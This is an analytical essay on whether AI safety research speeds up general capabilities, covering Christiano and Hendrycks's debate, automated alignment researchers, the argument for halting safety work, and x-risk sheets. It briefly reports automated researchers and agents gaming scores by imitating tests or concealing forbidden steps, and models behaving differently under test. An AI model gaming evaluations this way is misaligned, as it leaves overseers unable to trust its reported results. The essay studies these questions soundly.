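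In terms of the formula, a standing ban on work with capabilities externalities forfeits all the safety progress that work would have produced, rather than only the part lost by postponing it. If the best way to make models follow their developers' intentions also makes them more useful, and will continue to do so, a field that keeps to such a ban will never get the safety benefit.

Hendrycks and Woodside, however, saw more reason to accept capabilities externalities if other ways to make progress ran out, so they were not proposing a permanent ban. Researchers can also postpone some work that has externalities. A training method has a capabilities externality only while developers aren't using it or something equally good. Once companies adopt it for commercial reasons, safety researchers can study and improve its effect on safety without adding much to capabilities.

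The same fact could support the opposite conclusion, since work that others are about to do anyway causes little acceleration if safety researchers do it first. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* calls this argument dangerous. It claims that the downsides of such work are much higher than they appear, and that a merely plausible case for advancing capabilities isn't enough. This puts the burden of proof on researchers who want to go ahead, whereas Christiano asked for calculations from people who wanted them to stop.

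### Advancing some capabilities on purpose

Some people want to advance the capabilities they think would help safety most. Greenblatt and Stastny, two AI safety researchers, want AI systems to be able to take over safety research entirely at an earlier date, relative to when AI reaches more dangerous milestones. They think such systems would have to be broadly aligned, good at AI research and good at untidy conceptual questions, and that handing over safety research is less risky while models are less capable. They would like to avoid accelerating the dangerous milestones but accept that some general acceleration might be unavoidable. Others have started work on conceptual reasoning, which deals with questions, such as those in philosophy, that have no known correct answers to check against. Wei Dai, another writer on AI risk, has suggested making AI systems better at strategy, so that they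 might recognise that rapid self-improvement is too dangerous and help people arrange a pause. He cautioned that misaligned systems could use the same skill to take power.

Christiano's formula needs a refinement before it can deal with these proposals, because it has a single term for acceleration and they concern the order of two events. Suppose that AI will be able to automate safety research in 60 months and will become able to overpower humanity in 84. That leaves 24 months in which automated researchers can work on the problem. A project that brought the earlier date forward by 12 months and the later one by 3 would lengthen this period to 33 months, although very powerful AI would arrive sooner. If the project brought both dates forward by 12 months, the period would still be 24 months long, and people would have lost a year of preparation. (All these numbers are invented.)

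In an essay on capability restraint, his term for slowing or limiting AI development, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, explains why such a period matters. He regards automated alignment research as central because human alignment researchers are "too scarce and slow", but adds that even if AI systems do most or all of the work, the time they have still matters. Automation is therefore a reason for restraint as well as a partial substitute for it. If automated researchers can do in a month what people now do in several years, losing a month at that stage means losing far more research than losing a month today, and X rises accordingly.

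Carlsmith wants developers and governments to be able to slow down when safety requires it, and he does not argue for advancing capabilities to get automated researchers sooner. But he thinks restraint has to leave room for the alignment research it is meant to allow time for, which a complete halt to AI research could also stop. He also disagrees with people who want the safety community to give up technical work and promote restraint almost exclusively. A company could drop out of the race and keep producing safety research for everyone, although it would fall behind the most capable models.

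Opponents of deliberate acceleration doubt that anyone can make AI useful for alignment research sooner without also making it useful for general AI research sooner. Current systems are poor at research partly because they judge evidence badly, struggle with untidy conceptual problems and become unreliable where they can't check their answers. These weaknesses hold back both kinds of research. Skills developed for one purpose also carry over to others. Training on logic puzzles has improved models' performance on unrelated mathematics tests. Asking a model to think step by step, which seemed a harmless way to get more careful answers, helped inspire the training techniques behind later reasoning models.

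Supporters of acceleration sometimes say both that better conceptual reasoning is within reach because the laboratories have neglected it, and that outsiders are unlikely to speed up AI because the laboratories have already found all the easy improvements. Both claims can be true only if conceptual reasoning contributes little to general capabilities, which is the point in dispute. The supporters' case would be stronger with examples of someone improving a narrow ability in language models by a method that had no wider use.

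Even a system that is good at alignment research may not do it faithfully. If lack of trust is the obstacle to handing the research over to AI systems, then work on honesty or on models that behave differently when they recognise a test would help at least as much as better reasoning, and would probably have a smaller capabilities externality.

These proposals fail the stricter form of the criterion because Hendrycks counted the ability to do research as a general capability, along with reasoning and planning. Under the weaker form, a supporter could still try to show that a project speeds up safety research more than it speeds up other research, but no existing test score compares those two rates.

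### Automated researchers in August 2026

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether current AI systems can do some of this work. They built automated researchers from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and set them to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small language models, including deception, flattery of the user's opinions, power seeking and compliance with disguised harmful requests. The work came out of an Anthropic fellowship programme, so the company has an interest in the result.

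Five automated researchers worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. In every round, each of them read a survey of earlier work and a ranking of the methods tried so far, proposed a method and wrote a short paper describing it. Another AI system checked the program code. The automated researcher then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and a separate program scored the result on three to five safety tests. For each test the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

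Share closed = (score − baseline) ÷ (optimum − baseline)

A model whose score rose from 0.40 to 0.85 on a test with a maximum of 1 would have closed 75 per cent of the gap to the maximum (0.45/0.60). Chen and colleagues combined the tests with a geometric mean, which multiplies n scores together and takes the nth root, so a method scored zero overall if even one test showed no improvement.

On all ten failures, the top-ranked method also beat the untrained model on another safety test that the automated researchers had never seen. The methods selected for wider testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and in nearly all comparisons they reduced misbehaviour in simulated conversations designed to provoke it. Twenty-eight people with experience in AI safety research contributed 30 ideas on seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. The best automated method beat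 the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On deception, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the automated researchers closed 85 per cent of the gap and the humans 20 per cent.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favors the automated researchers. The humans could not test and revise their ideas, whereas the automated figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts and so includes some luck. The geometric mean also penalized people working without feedback, because they could not discover that an otherwise good idea left one test unimproved. The difference in cost is more impressive, since an automated researcher costs about $4 an hour and the humans were paid $150 an hour.

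Applying the criterion requires knowing whether the methods raised general capabilities. Chen and colleagues tested the trained models on general knowledge, school mathematics and following instructions, but only to reject methods that made a model worse. They disqualified a method if the 95 per cent confidence interval for the trained model's score on any of these tests lay entirely below the original model's. A method that made the model much more capable would have passed. Their ban on copying the behaviour of stronger models ruled out one obvious way to produce such gains, and half an hour of training may be too short to produce large gains in other ways. Still, the check was designed to keep models useful, and measuring capabilities externalities would require looking for gains as well as losses.

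The system that found the methods is a larger concern than the methods themselves. It searches for ways to improve test scores, and a developer might replace the safety tests with tests of reasoning or programming. Chen and colleagues have published the system's code. Hendrycks and Mazeika advise asking whether others could use a method to increase general capabilities. That advice clearly applies here, though the companies best placed to use the system this way probably have similar ones already.

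In another respect, the study is close to what both Hendrycks and Christiano recommended. It applied a model that a company had already built to safety work, without first making the model better at research. The result is therefore weak support for deliberately accelerating alignment-relevant capabilities, since ordinary development had already produced sufficient ability for this task. Starting the automated researchers from human ideas did not improve their results, which suggests that they were not limited by a lack of good research directions.

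All this concerns failures that existing tests can measure. The paper's title on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, is broader, but "well-characterized" describes the result better. *Can we safely automate alignment research* describes a large role for automated researchers in experimental work of this sort, including tests of methods for overseeing AI systems and for detecting hidden plans. Even in such work, the scores need checking. Chen and colleagues detected cheating, such as building training data to imitate a test or concealing a forbidden step, in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 research runs and excluded those runs. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three cases at the organisation Arcadia Impact in which researchers struggled to understand hundreds of jargon-filled contributions from AI agents. Some agents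 cheated openly when told to raise a score, and the scores often did not reflect the purpose of the task.

The difficulty is greater when no test can settle whether an answer is right. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) predicts that automated research on such questions will contain systematic errors that nobody detects. Training tends to remove the mistakes that human reviewers notice and leave the ones they miss, and AI systems built from the same model and data may repeat one another's mistakes. The paper concludes that developers must train AI agents to do these hard-to-check tasks reliably. Such training could make automated alignment research far more trustworthy, but it could also improve judgement on questions without a checkable answer, which is one of the abilities that general AI research lacks.

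## The case that safety work speeds AI even when test scores do not rise

Suppose researchers find a method that improves a model's calibration without changing its answers. No capability score rises, so the method passes even the stricter form of the criterion. But a hospital that had refused to buy the model because nobody could tell which answers were guesses may now buy it, and the developer can spend the income on a larger model. People who worry about such cases think the criterion counts too few of the ways safety work can speed up AI.

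*Safety isn't safety without a social model* claims that advances in safety and alignment "almost always shorten AI timelines". When researchers learn how to make an AI system do what people want, companies use the knowledge to release products sooner and to build better tools for their own programmers. Those tools speed up AI development directly, since an obedient coding assistant will help build an unsafe system if its user asks. A truthful model will also answer questions from someone building one. The post bases these claims on about fifteen years of following the debate and offers no measurements. It asks researchers to work out who will receive their ideas and what those people will do with them. It does not ask them to stop, and it accepts that shorter timelines sometimes make people safer.

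### From safety work to a risky deployment

A company might hold back a very powerful system because its failures would make it unprofitable, or because the people in charge fear that it would kill them. Safety research can weaken both reasons.

A house-cleaning robot rewarded only for removing dust may throw out dusty valuables or rip open a cushion to get at the dust inside, and nobody will buy a robot that occasionally kills a baby. Its developer has no profitable product until safety researchers solve these problems. Once they do, the company can build on the robot to make more powerful successors. If one of those successors suddenly gains a new ability, such as recognising when it is in a test, the old solutions may fail without warning.

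Safety work can also reduce a known risk to a level that a developer will accept but humanity should not. The people who decide on a release could die in a catastrophe, but they don't bear the losses to everyone else and to later generations, so they will probably tolerate too much risk. Suppose a company will release a system if the chance of catastrophe is below 10 per cent. A safety team cuts the chance for its best system from 20 per cent to 5 per cent, and the company releases it. If the company would otherwise have kept the system in the laboratory, the team's success has created a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe. If the company would have released it anyway, the team has reduced the chance by 15 percentage points.

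Let q be the probability that the company would have released the system without the safety work. The work then does net harm if

q × (risk before) < (risk after)

which here means a q below 25 per cent. If the team had only got the risk down to 9 per cent, just enough to change the decision, the work would do harm at any q below 45 per cent. Small improvements that tip a decision are therefore the most worrying. The calculation treats an unreleased system as harmless and ignores whatever good the system might do.

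Competition pushes q up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tests whether people choosing between safe and unsafe development in a race respond mainly to the level of risk, their own attitude to risk or the state of the competition. As its title indicates, falling behind drove unsafe choices. If companies behave similarly, one that trails its rivals may well release the 20 per cent system, in which case the safety team does good. But an idealised experiment is only weak evidence about how company boards behave.

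The last way safety work can speed AI is by creating false confidence. For example, safety researchers might remove the small faults from an AI that balances an electricity company's grid, so that it runs for ten years without a serious blackout. The managers might then take this record as evidence that they can safely hand the whole grid to a far more powerful system. More generally, if people are about to deploy very powerful AI, there have probably been few major AI disasters beforehand, and those in charge may underestimate the danger as a result.

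The importance of these routes depends on how AI systems fail. If the harm is a matter of degree, each improvement reduces it somewhat. If a system is either safe or catastrophic and safety is very hard to achieve, a modest amount of research may make the system good enough to sell while barely changing the chance that it is safe.

The effect of safety work also depends on whether someone else would have done it. A company will pay to stop its chatbot from making racist remarks, so an outside researcher who solves that problem changes little. Few companies will pay for abstract theory about the behaviour of very powerful agents, so a researcher in that field adds something that would not otherwise have existed. That work is valuable if it makes such agents safe, but especially harmful if it makes an agent that is only nearly safe profitable.

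### What counts as a capability

Christiano pointed to the commercial value of safety research in his exchange with Hendrycks in the comments on *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, although he was arguing for more tolerance of externalities. He wrote that unreliability keeps companies from using machine learning in many applications, so any robustness research that works on practical systems makes products more valuable. He disagreed even more strongly with Hendrycks's claim that honesty research has no externalities, because confident false statements were a major obstacle to, for example, any release by Google. The interview lends him some support, since the interviewer mentioned that Google had told its employees its system was too imperfect and could harm the company's reputation.

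Christiano expected much safety progress to come from solving problems that people already have, and such solutions are nearly always worth money. He complained that people seemed to use "capabilities" to mean "anything that makes AI more valuable in the short term", a definition he found very fuzzy. He thought the argument against externalities was particularly inappropriate when the word was used this way.

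Hendrycks accepted that robustness can make a product more valuable, but he did not equate value with general capabilities. He limited his rule to general capabilities because people can measure them and they are a dominant factor in AI development. ImageNet accuracy provides such a measure, at least in vision. The claim that general capabilities are a dominant factor is a judgement. Hendrycks gave no estimate of how much AI development comes from better models and how much from wider sales, and the two are hard to separate when sales pay for the next model.

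His list of general capabilities includes helpfulness and "executing clear instructions", so obedience, the clearest commercial case in *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, also fails his test. That narrows the dispute to properties such as calibration, honesty and resistance to attack, which make a model easier to trust without making it better at its tasks.

The Google example is not quite an example of honesty either, because a model that confidently states a falsehood may be wrong rather than dishonest. Such a model needs better information, which Hendrycks counts as a capability, or better calibration. Calibration seems to be the best example for Christiano's side, because a model whose stated confidence matches its accuracy can be much easier to sell than a poorly calibrated model with the same knowledge.

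Part of the disagreement arises because "capability" can mean either what a system can do or what people can get done with it. Safety research aims at systems that do what their users intend, so it raises capability in the second sense almost by definition. Hendrycks has mostly used the first sense. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which he coauthored, criticizes the unclear relationship between safety benchmarks and general capabilities, and its examples of those capabilities are knowledge and reasoning. A funder could reasonably use his definition for a test that outsiders can check and also ask who is waiting to deploy the result.

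### The argument for stopping

Some people accept that safety research helps companies sell AI and conclude that researchers should stop doing it, or at least keep the results from the companies. They argue that AI systems currently fail in ways people can see and manage. Researchers who fix these failures give developers a large economic benefit for free, and the failures that remain will be too subtle for anyone to anticipate. If researchers stopped fixing the visible failures, AI would spread somewhat more slowly, and the public could judge developers by their systems' mistakes while the damage was still bearable.

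Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, gave the reasoning its most rigorous form. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground she asks for chalk, which would improve her grip and let her climb higher but would not prevent the fall. It would be wrong to give it to her, because she would break a few bones if she fell now and might die if she fell later. The version for AI has four premises:

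1. A safety failure will occur.
2. The more powerful AI is expected to be at its first failure, the worse the expected outcome.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

A "failure" here is an event that directly causes at least 10,000 deaths. Cappelen and his coauthors presented the argument as a puzzle, in which "apparently sound reasoning" leads to "a highly implausible conclusion", but found it hard to refute. An optimist might reject the first premise and expect safety to improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and his coauthors reply that every safety measure depends on fallible people, and that near-perfect safety requires ever finer control, whereas doing great damage does not.

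A small calculation shows how much depends on the first premise. Suppose AI passes through numbered levels of power, the chance of failure at each level is p, and a failure at level k does k units of damage and ends development. If development stops at level n in any case, then

Expected damage = p × [1 + 2(1 − p) + 3(1 − p)² + … + n(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹]

Safety work lowers p from 50 to 10 per cent in this example.

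| Last level, n (all numbers invented) | Expected damage without safety work | Expected damage with safety work |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| No limit | 2.0 | 10.0 |

If there is no limit to the number of levels, failure is certain and the safety work makes the expected damage five times as great. If there are only five levels, the same work reduces the expected damage, because there is a 59 per cent chance that nothing fails. Whether the safety work helps depends on how many levels there are and how much safer it makes each one.

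The calculation also assumes that the first failure ends development. I expect defenders of safety research to contest this assumption most, so it needs separate support.

Governments might halt AI development after a disaster that kills 10,000 people, but companies might also repair the system and continue without the safety work. The possible damage may also have a limit. If extinction is the worst possible outcome, then once a system is powerful enough to cause it, more power cannot make a failure worse, and safety work can only help. Cappelen and his coauthors acknowledge this possibility but doubt that such a limit exists, since an AI system might do worse things to people than kill them.

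*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) also assumes that danger rises with capability, but in its model safety research builds up knowledge that lowers the hazard at every later level of capability. If safety research stopped while capability research continued, each later system would be more dangerous than it needed to be. This result assumes that the knowledge carries over to later systems, but people who want to stop safety research deny that solutions for present systems will work on very powerful ones.

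Another reply is that the effect is small. More than ten times as many people may be working on capabilities as on safety. If the two groups are equally talented, moving every safety researcher to capabilities would speed that work up by less than 10 per cent. If safety researchers stopped publishing and this halved their pace, secrecy would therefore slow safety far more than it slowed capabilities. The comparison is rough because it only counts people, and a single method that makes a product saleable could matter more than its inventors' share of the workforce suggests.

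Stopping such safety work would not ensure that failures stay visible either. A model can make obvious mistakes while concealing dangerous plans, so leaving the mistakes unfixed does not keep the plans from developing. Developers who cannot make their models reliable might also try to get more value from them by making them more capable.

A less drastic proposal is to work on problems that will appear only in more powerful systems. This would avoid much of the commercial effect, since the solutions are worth little to companies today, but researchers would have trouble testing those solutions before such systems exist.

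### The replies of Hendrycks and Woodside

Hendrycks and Woodside judged the commercial effect of safety work to be very small but gave no measurements. The difference in numbers of researchers makes their judgement plausible, but others have guessed at much larger effects. A reply to *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities, and credited most of ChatGPT's success to training on human feedback. The post itself held that such training mattered little to revenue.

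Even if a safety project speeds AI much less than capabilities research does, that effect may still be significant compared with the project's safety gain. Christiano's formula for net benefit compares the two, and a project with a negligible safety gain could fail that test because of its commercial effect alone.

They also replied that the worry would rule out too much. Any discussion of existential risk draws attention to AI and could attract investment, so a person who objected to anything that hastens AI would have to stop warning people about the danger. This argument needs no data, and it defeats a rule against hastening AI at all. But a critic who weighs each effect can consistently accept public warnings, which may lead to regulation, and reject a robustness project that mainly helps a company sell its product. The reply also creates some difficulty for Hendrycks's stricter standard,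 which rejects projects that produce even small gains in general capabilities. He can answer that those gains are measurable, but that does not make the harm any larger.

In the exchange with Christiano, Hendrycks added that people who count every bad side effect end up wanting to defund useful safety work because it might create a false sense of security. He wrote that safety engineering teaches that this is the wrong policy in any industry. He cited no cases, so his reply rests on an analogy. Cappelen and his coauthors explain where that analogy may fail. Sterilising surgical instruments doesn't make them more dangerous over time, and locking a door doesn't produce more powerful burglars. Maintenance checklists may have contributed to larger aircraft and so to deadlier crashes, but most people think air travel is worth it. If manufacturers were moving towards aircraft that carried millions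 of people, the argument against checklists would be stronger.

The analogy still supports a more modest policy. An engineer who fears that a safety device will make users careless can tell them what it does not protect against. Withholding the device would expose them to the dangers it prevents. AI researchers can likewise state which failures their method does not address, although a company under pressure from its rivals may release the system anyway.

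## The x-risk sheet and the dispute over questionnaires

Hendrycks and Mazeika published their x-risk sheet with a reason for every item and with examples filled in for five existing papers. Authors answer seven of the 15 items in writing and the other eight with a checkbox, where a tick always indicates a possible weakness. According to the instructions, no single answer settles whether a paper is relevant to reducing existential risk.

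### The language of the answers

Most of the sheet's vocabulary comes from safety engineering, including hazard, exposure and vulnerability, the three factors in the risk formula. A hazard is a source of danger. It can be inherent in a system, like toxic chemicals in a factory, or systemic, meaning it comes from the surrounding organisation or society, like managers who neglect safety. Exposure is how much people, property or other systems come into contact with a hazard, and vulnerability is how easily the hazard can damage them. A failure mode is a particular way a system can fail.

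Authors describe the direct and diffuse effects of their work separately. Direct effects are on a specific hazard, vulnerability or failure mode, while diffuse effects are on conditions that make many different accidents more or less likely. For example, plant operators who hear false alarms all day start to ignore alarms, so a more accurate detector can make the plant safer even if nobody can name the accident it will prevent. Hendrycks and Mazeika also count safety culture, the cost of adding safety features, the resources of safety teams, pressure from competitors, and regulation as diffuse factors.

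The x-risk sheet includes an item on diffuse effects because accidents in complex systems often have several causes that reinforce one another. If researchers had to show that their work directly prevents a catastrophe, much useful work would look irrelevant. This is a good reason to include the item, but allowing indirect effects also makes the item very easy to fill in. Four of the five completed sheets list safety culture among the things the paper improves, and almost any paper on a safety topic could claim the same.

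### The fifteen items

The first four items call for written answers about long-term impact. In item 1, authors make the overall case that their work reduces existential risk, and the guidance encourages them to answer likely objections or state what would change their minds. In item 2 they list the direct effects. The guidance suggests about twenty dangers to consider, such as weaponised AI, AI systems that collude, and "value lock-in", in which one group's values become permanent. In item 3 they list the diffuse effects. In item 4 they describe a future scenario in which this line of research could prevent a sudden, large-scale loss of life. Authors who can't think of one may describe another large benefit instead, so the item distinguishes research that might prevent a catastrophe from research that would only be useful in other ways.

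The tick boxes are items 5 to 8, which concern weaknesses that could stop the work from having any effect, and items 11 to 14, which concern capabilities externalities.

| Item | Authors tick the box if | What a tick suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 5. Result fragility | The findings rest on strong theoretical assumptions, lack tests on leading tasks or models, or depend heavily on the exact training settings | The work is less likely to influence how people build AI |
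| 6. Problem difficulty | No practical system could plausibly do the task much better than people | Human-level AI may make the research obsolete |
| 7. Human unreliability | The approach depends strongly on handcrafted features, expert supervision or reliable people | Methods that need less human input may overtake it, or human error may defeat it |
| 8. Competitive pressures | The approach trades off strongly against general capabilities or economic value | Developers will not use it unless firm regulation requires it |
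| 11. General tasks | The work makes progress on tasks that capabilities researchers usually study | It has a capabilities externality |
| 12. General goals | The work improves or helps research on general prediction, efficiency, reasoning, planning, following clear instructions or similar abilities | It has a capabilities externality |
| 13. Correlation with general aptitude | Among people, general cognitive ability or education strongly predicts skill at the task | A gain at the task may be a gain in general intelligence |
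| 14. Safety via capabilities | Safety improves along with other capabilities or because of them | The capabilities externality may be relatively large |

The reasoning behind item 6 is the least obvious. If people already do a task about as well as any system could, an AI with human-level abilities will probably do it well too, without special research. But people cannot find hidden behaviour in a neural network just by inspecting it unaided, so a human-level AI would not automatically be able to either.

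In item 9, between the two groups of boxes, authors explain how their work improves safety more than it improves general capabilities. The simplest way is to argue that it improves safety and has no appreciable capabilities externality. In item 10, "red teaming", they describe a way in which the work could hasten general capabilities or the onset of existential risks. Someone who worries that a safety method will help a company sell its models could say so here, even if no capability score goes up. Item 15 is for qualifications and remaining points.

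A method can do badly on this sheet by reducing capabilities too much (item 8) or by adding to them (items 11 to 14). Methods that leave capabilities roughly unchanged do best, which fits the stricter version of the criterion. But no item requires a number, so a team could complete the sheet without taking any of the measurements that Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend elsewhere in their guide. The boxes also have no thresholds, so authors have to decide how large an effect deserves a tick.

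### A completed sheet

One of the five completed sheets covers *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, a 2021 paper by Hendrycks, Mazeika and seven colleagues. They built a test from 25 text adventure games, in which a player reads descriptions and types commands. They annotated each game's source code to score agents for morally good actions, such as acts of kindness, and bad ones, such as killing. They compared several agents and developed an "artificial conscience" that reduces immoral behaviour.

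In the overview, they argue that this work reduces proxy misspecification, in which developers give AI systems measurable goals that only stand in for what people want. A website that recommends videos to maximise viewing time, for instance, may harm its users' wellbeing. The researchers also raise the objection that the games offer few opportunities to seek power and so may have little to do with existential risk. They reply that current agents cannot avoid even blatantly harmful actions, and that teaching agents basic human values is a necessary first step.

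The x-risk sheet for the artificial conscience lists reductions in inherent hazards and proxy misspecification as direct effects. It compares the artificial conscience to an interlock, a device that keeps a machine from running in a dangerous state, such as the door switch in a microwave oven. It adds that someone could remove the safeguard. The diffuse effects it lists include standards, test requirements, safety culture and a concrete measure that other researchers can try to improve. In the scenario in item 4, AI systems control safety-critical equipment and do massive harm because they are ignorant of basic human values.

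These answers explain how the researchers get from text games to a catastrophe, so a reader can challenge any step. But the answers contain no evidence for the longest step, from an agent that behaves well in a game to one that behaves well when it controls a power station, and no item on the form requires any.

On the balance between safety and capabilities, they argue that their games overlap with Jericho, an existing collection, so they have not given other researchers many new environments for building more capable agents. Under red teaming, they admit that their changes to a software library, Hugging Face Transformers, contribute "to general capabilities research". They modified the library to produce text from the language model GPT-2 more efficiently, so that they could finish their experiments in a reasonable time.

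Item 12 lists efficiency among its general goals and covers even work that only helps research towards such a goal. Yet they left that box empty, explaining in item 15 that the modification was a minor part of their work and that other tools already offered similar speedups.

Going by the item's wording, they should have ticked the box. Their explanation is that the effect was small, which is probably true, but they could have ticked the box and still said so. A funder who looked only at the boxes would miss the externality, which the researchers admitted and excused in their written answers.

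They treated human unreliability similarly. People created the games and labelled the data, but they left the box empty because their methods do not depend on human reliability once in operation. In both cases they resolved a doubt in their own favour on a sheet meant to show others how to fill in the form.

### The other completed sheets

The sheet on adversarial training, or training on images altered to fool the model, has the opposite difficulty. The method lowers accuracy on ordinary images and considerably raises the cost of training, so it is easy to argue that it adds no capabilities but hard to argue that companies will use it. Hendrycks and Mazeika concede that most real-world image classifiers don't use it, but hope that further research will lower the cost.

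Under red teaming, they note that other researchers have used adversarial training to improve language models, but they leave items 11 and 12 unticked because the improvement was a one-off with limited potential and was not part of the paper in question. This conflicts with their advice that researchers should find out whether people can use a method to increase general capabilities. If later uses by other people don't count, the sheet can't detect the externalities those uses create.

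Outlier Exposure trains anomaly detectors on a wide range of real anomalies, which also makes them better at detecting kinds they have not encountered. The red-teaming answer on its sheet is more probing. Better anomaly detectors could help a totalitarian government entrench itself. They could also improve active learning, in which a model selects the examples from which it would learn most, and so raise general capabilities. Hendrycks and Mazeika left item 12 unticked because they had seen little crossover between anomaly detection and active learning. Critics can check that prediction against later research.

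Neural Cleanse is a method for finding and removing trojans. Its drawback is social, since safety work can make a risky use of AI more acceptable. Armed forces that could reliably detect trojans might trust AI more and build more weapons with it. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that the incentives to build such weapons would be strong anyway, and that the same tools make it harder for an enemy to take control of an AI system. They are fairly confident that the work reduces risk overall, but give no estimate of either effect.

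The remaining sheet covers *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, which proves that, under certain assumptions, agents that pursue their goals optimally tend to seek power. The full red teaming answer is "N/A". One possible objection is that a proof that power is useful for many goals might interest someone who wants to build more effective agents. This is far-fetched, but authors are supposed to look for objections under this item.

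All five papers predate the sheet, so the examples cannot show whether completing the form early would lead anyone to change a project. They are also all favourable, so they don't show what an honest sheet looks like for a paper that makes the balance worse. Three of the papers are by other researchers. Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote the reasoning about existential risk for those three, in places using "we" and "our work". This shows that a knowledgeable person can attach such reasoning to a finished paper, whether or not its authors had it in mind. Reasoning added this way is useful for teaching, but it is weak evidence of what motivated the research or how much it helps.

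### Prizes for written analyses

Later in 2022, researchers could win money for writing this kind of analysis. The ML Safety Workshop was held at NeurIPS, and its organisers believed it was the first workshop at a top machine learning conference to discuss existential risks explicitly. The ML Safety Newsletter announced $100,000 in prizes, with submissions due by 30 September. Half the money was for the best papers, and half was for papers that discussed how they related to reducing catastrophic or existential risks from AI.

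To win a prize for analysis, researchers had to explain adequately how their work related to existential risk and engage with existing arguments for such risks or strategies for reducing them. Because these prizes were separate, a researcher with modest results could still win one by thinking carefully about their significance. The papers presented that December covered subjects as different as the safety filter of an image generator and whether debate helps people answer questions correctly, so a standard form might have helped the judges compare them.

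However, the prizes were also biased, because they rewarded researchers for explaining how a paper helps to reduce risk. A researcher who concluded after careful thought that her paper had no bearing on existential risk, or slightly increased it, would have had little reason to enter.

### The dispute on LessWrong

Safetywashing means presenting work as safety progress when it is mainly capabilities progress or has little bearing on safety. Adam Scholl published a LessWrong post titled *Safetywashing* on 1 July 2022, two years before Ren, Basart and colleagues used the word in the title of their paper on benchmarks. Hendrycks commented that he and Mazeika had introduced x-risk sheets for this reason, and that researchers should include one if they claim their paper reduces existential risk from AI.

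Another commenter, apparently the user Bird Concept, was reminded of the safety questionnaires that psychology students had to complete before running an experiment. Most students did what they had already planned to do and fudged the form just before the deadline. The very conscientious ones used it to show how diligent they were at ticking boxes.

The commenter cited a paper on AI forecasting that ended with an x-risk sheet. According to the sheet, better forecasts could settle matters of fact for political leaders, who would then cope better with the upheaval that AI may cause. The commenter had spent about two years building a platform where skilled forecasters answered questions about AI, and had stopped because the work did not seem to matter for alignment. The commenter thought that an argument as abstract as the sheet's could be made for most AI papers, whether or not they really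 help with existential risk. Frequent use of the form would therefore increase safetywashing, in the commenter's view, because researchers with nothing to say about safety would feel pressure to say that their work helps.

Thomas Woodside, who then worked for Hendrycks, replied under the name ThomasW. He agreed that people would exploit safety questionnaires, but thought they were much more likely to exploit social influence, blog posts and vagueness. Without a sheet, the forecasting researchers could still have told funders that their paper was relevant to safety, and the critic would have had no written argument to challenge. A published answer is also the same for every audience, whereas in conversation researchers can adjust their story to the listener. And because the form is standard, authors can't discuss only the points that suit them.

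Woodside also thought the sheet would force people who present capabilities papers as safety papers to either admit it or make a "contorted and falsifiable" argument. This defence works better for the items on capabilities than for those on long-term impact, which were the ones the critic had attacked. An outsider can check whether a method makes models more efficient, or whether it belongs to a field that capabilities researchers already study, but nobody can soon check a claim that better forecasts will help political leaders through a crisis decades from now.

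Woodside said that no sheet could help funders who only check which boxes are ticked. If he is taken at his word, both men accepted that the form's usefulness depends on its readers. He said he would be a bit worried if every conference required the sheet, and preferred to require it only for papers that claim to be about AI safety or whose authors want AI safety funding. This restriction addresses the concern that researchers with no interest in safety will start making claims about it. It does less to prevent exaggeration, because people who want safety funding have the strongest reason to exaggerate.

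### What researchers wrote when a conference required it

NeurIPS had tried something similar in 2020, when it required authors to include a statement of their work's broader impact on society, both good and bad. The statements did not count towards the page limit, and authors whose work was very theoretical could write that the requirement did not apply to them. Unlike Woodside's proposal, the requirement covered every paper and had no standard questions. It is still evidence of how machine learning researchers behave when they have to write about the consequences of their work.

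*Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (Abuhamad and Rheault, 2020) reports a survey of 50 researchers, about three-quarters of whom had submitted a paper. The great majority of these spent less than two hours on the broader impact statement. More than 75 per cent believed reviewers had ignored it, and almost 90 per cent thought it unclear how reviewers would judge it. Some treated it as a "bureaucratic constraint", and one wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Another expected that authors would start copying from earlier papers and that the statements would become a formality.

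These responses closely resemble what the critic remembered of psychology students, but other respondents valued being made to think about the effects of their research. The survey was small and open to anyone who found it online, so its percentages are only a rough guide to opinion at the conference.

The statements provide better evidence. For *AI Ethics Statements* (2021), Ashurst, Hine and colleagues collected all 1,898 statements from the accepted papers. They averaged 169 words, or about seven sentences. The shortest read "Not applicable", much like the red-teaming answer on the sheet for *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. The longest, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's GPT-3 paper and discussed misuse, fairness and energy use in detail. About 10 per cent of authors in effect declined to write a statement.

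Authors also preferred to write about benefits. Ashurst and colleagues counted synonyms of four words and found that each statement contained an average of 4.6 for "positive", 3.6 for "negative", 1.3 for "strength" and 0.6 for "limitation". They call the method crude because an author can imply a benefit without using any of these words, for example by mentioning hospitals. But Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, found the same tendency when they read 300 randomly chosen statements. Some authors left out negative consequences or denied that there were any. Others wrote at length about benefits and then added a brief caveat, for example that armies might use any method of this kind.

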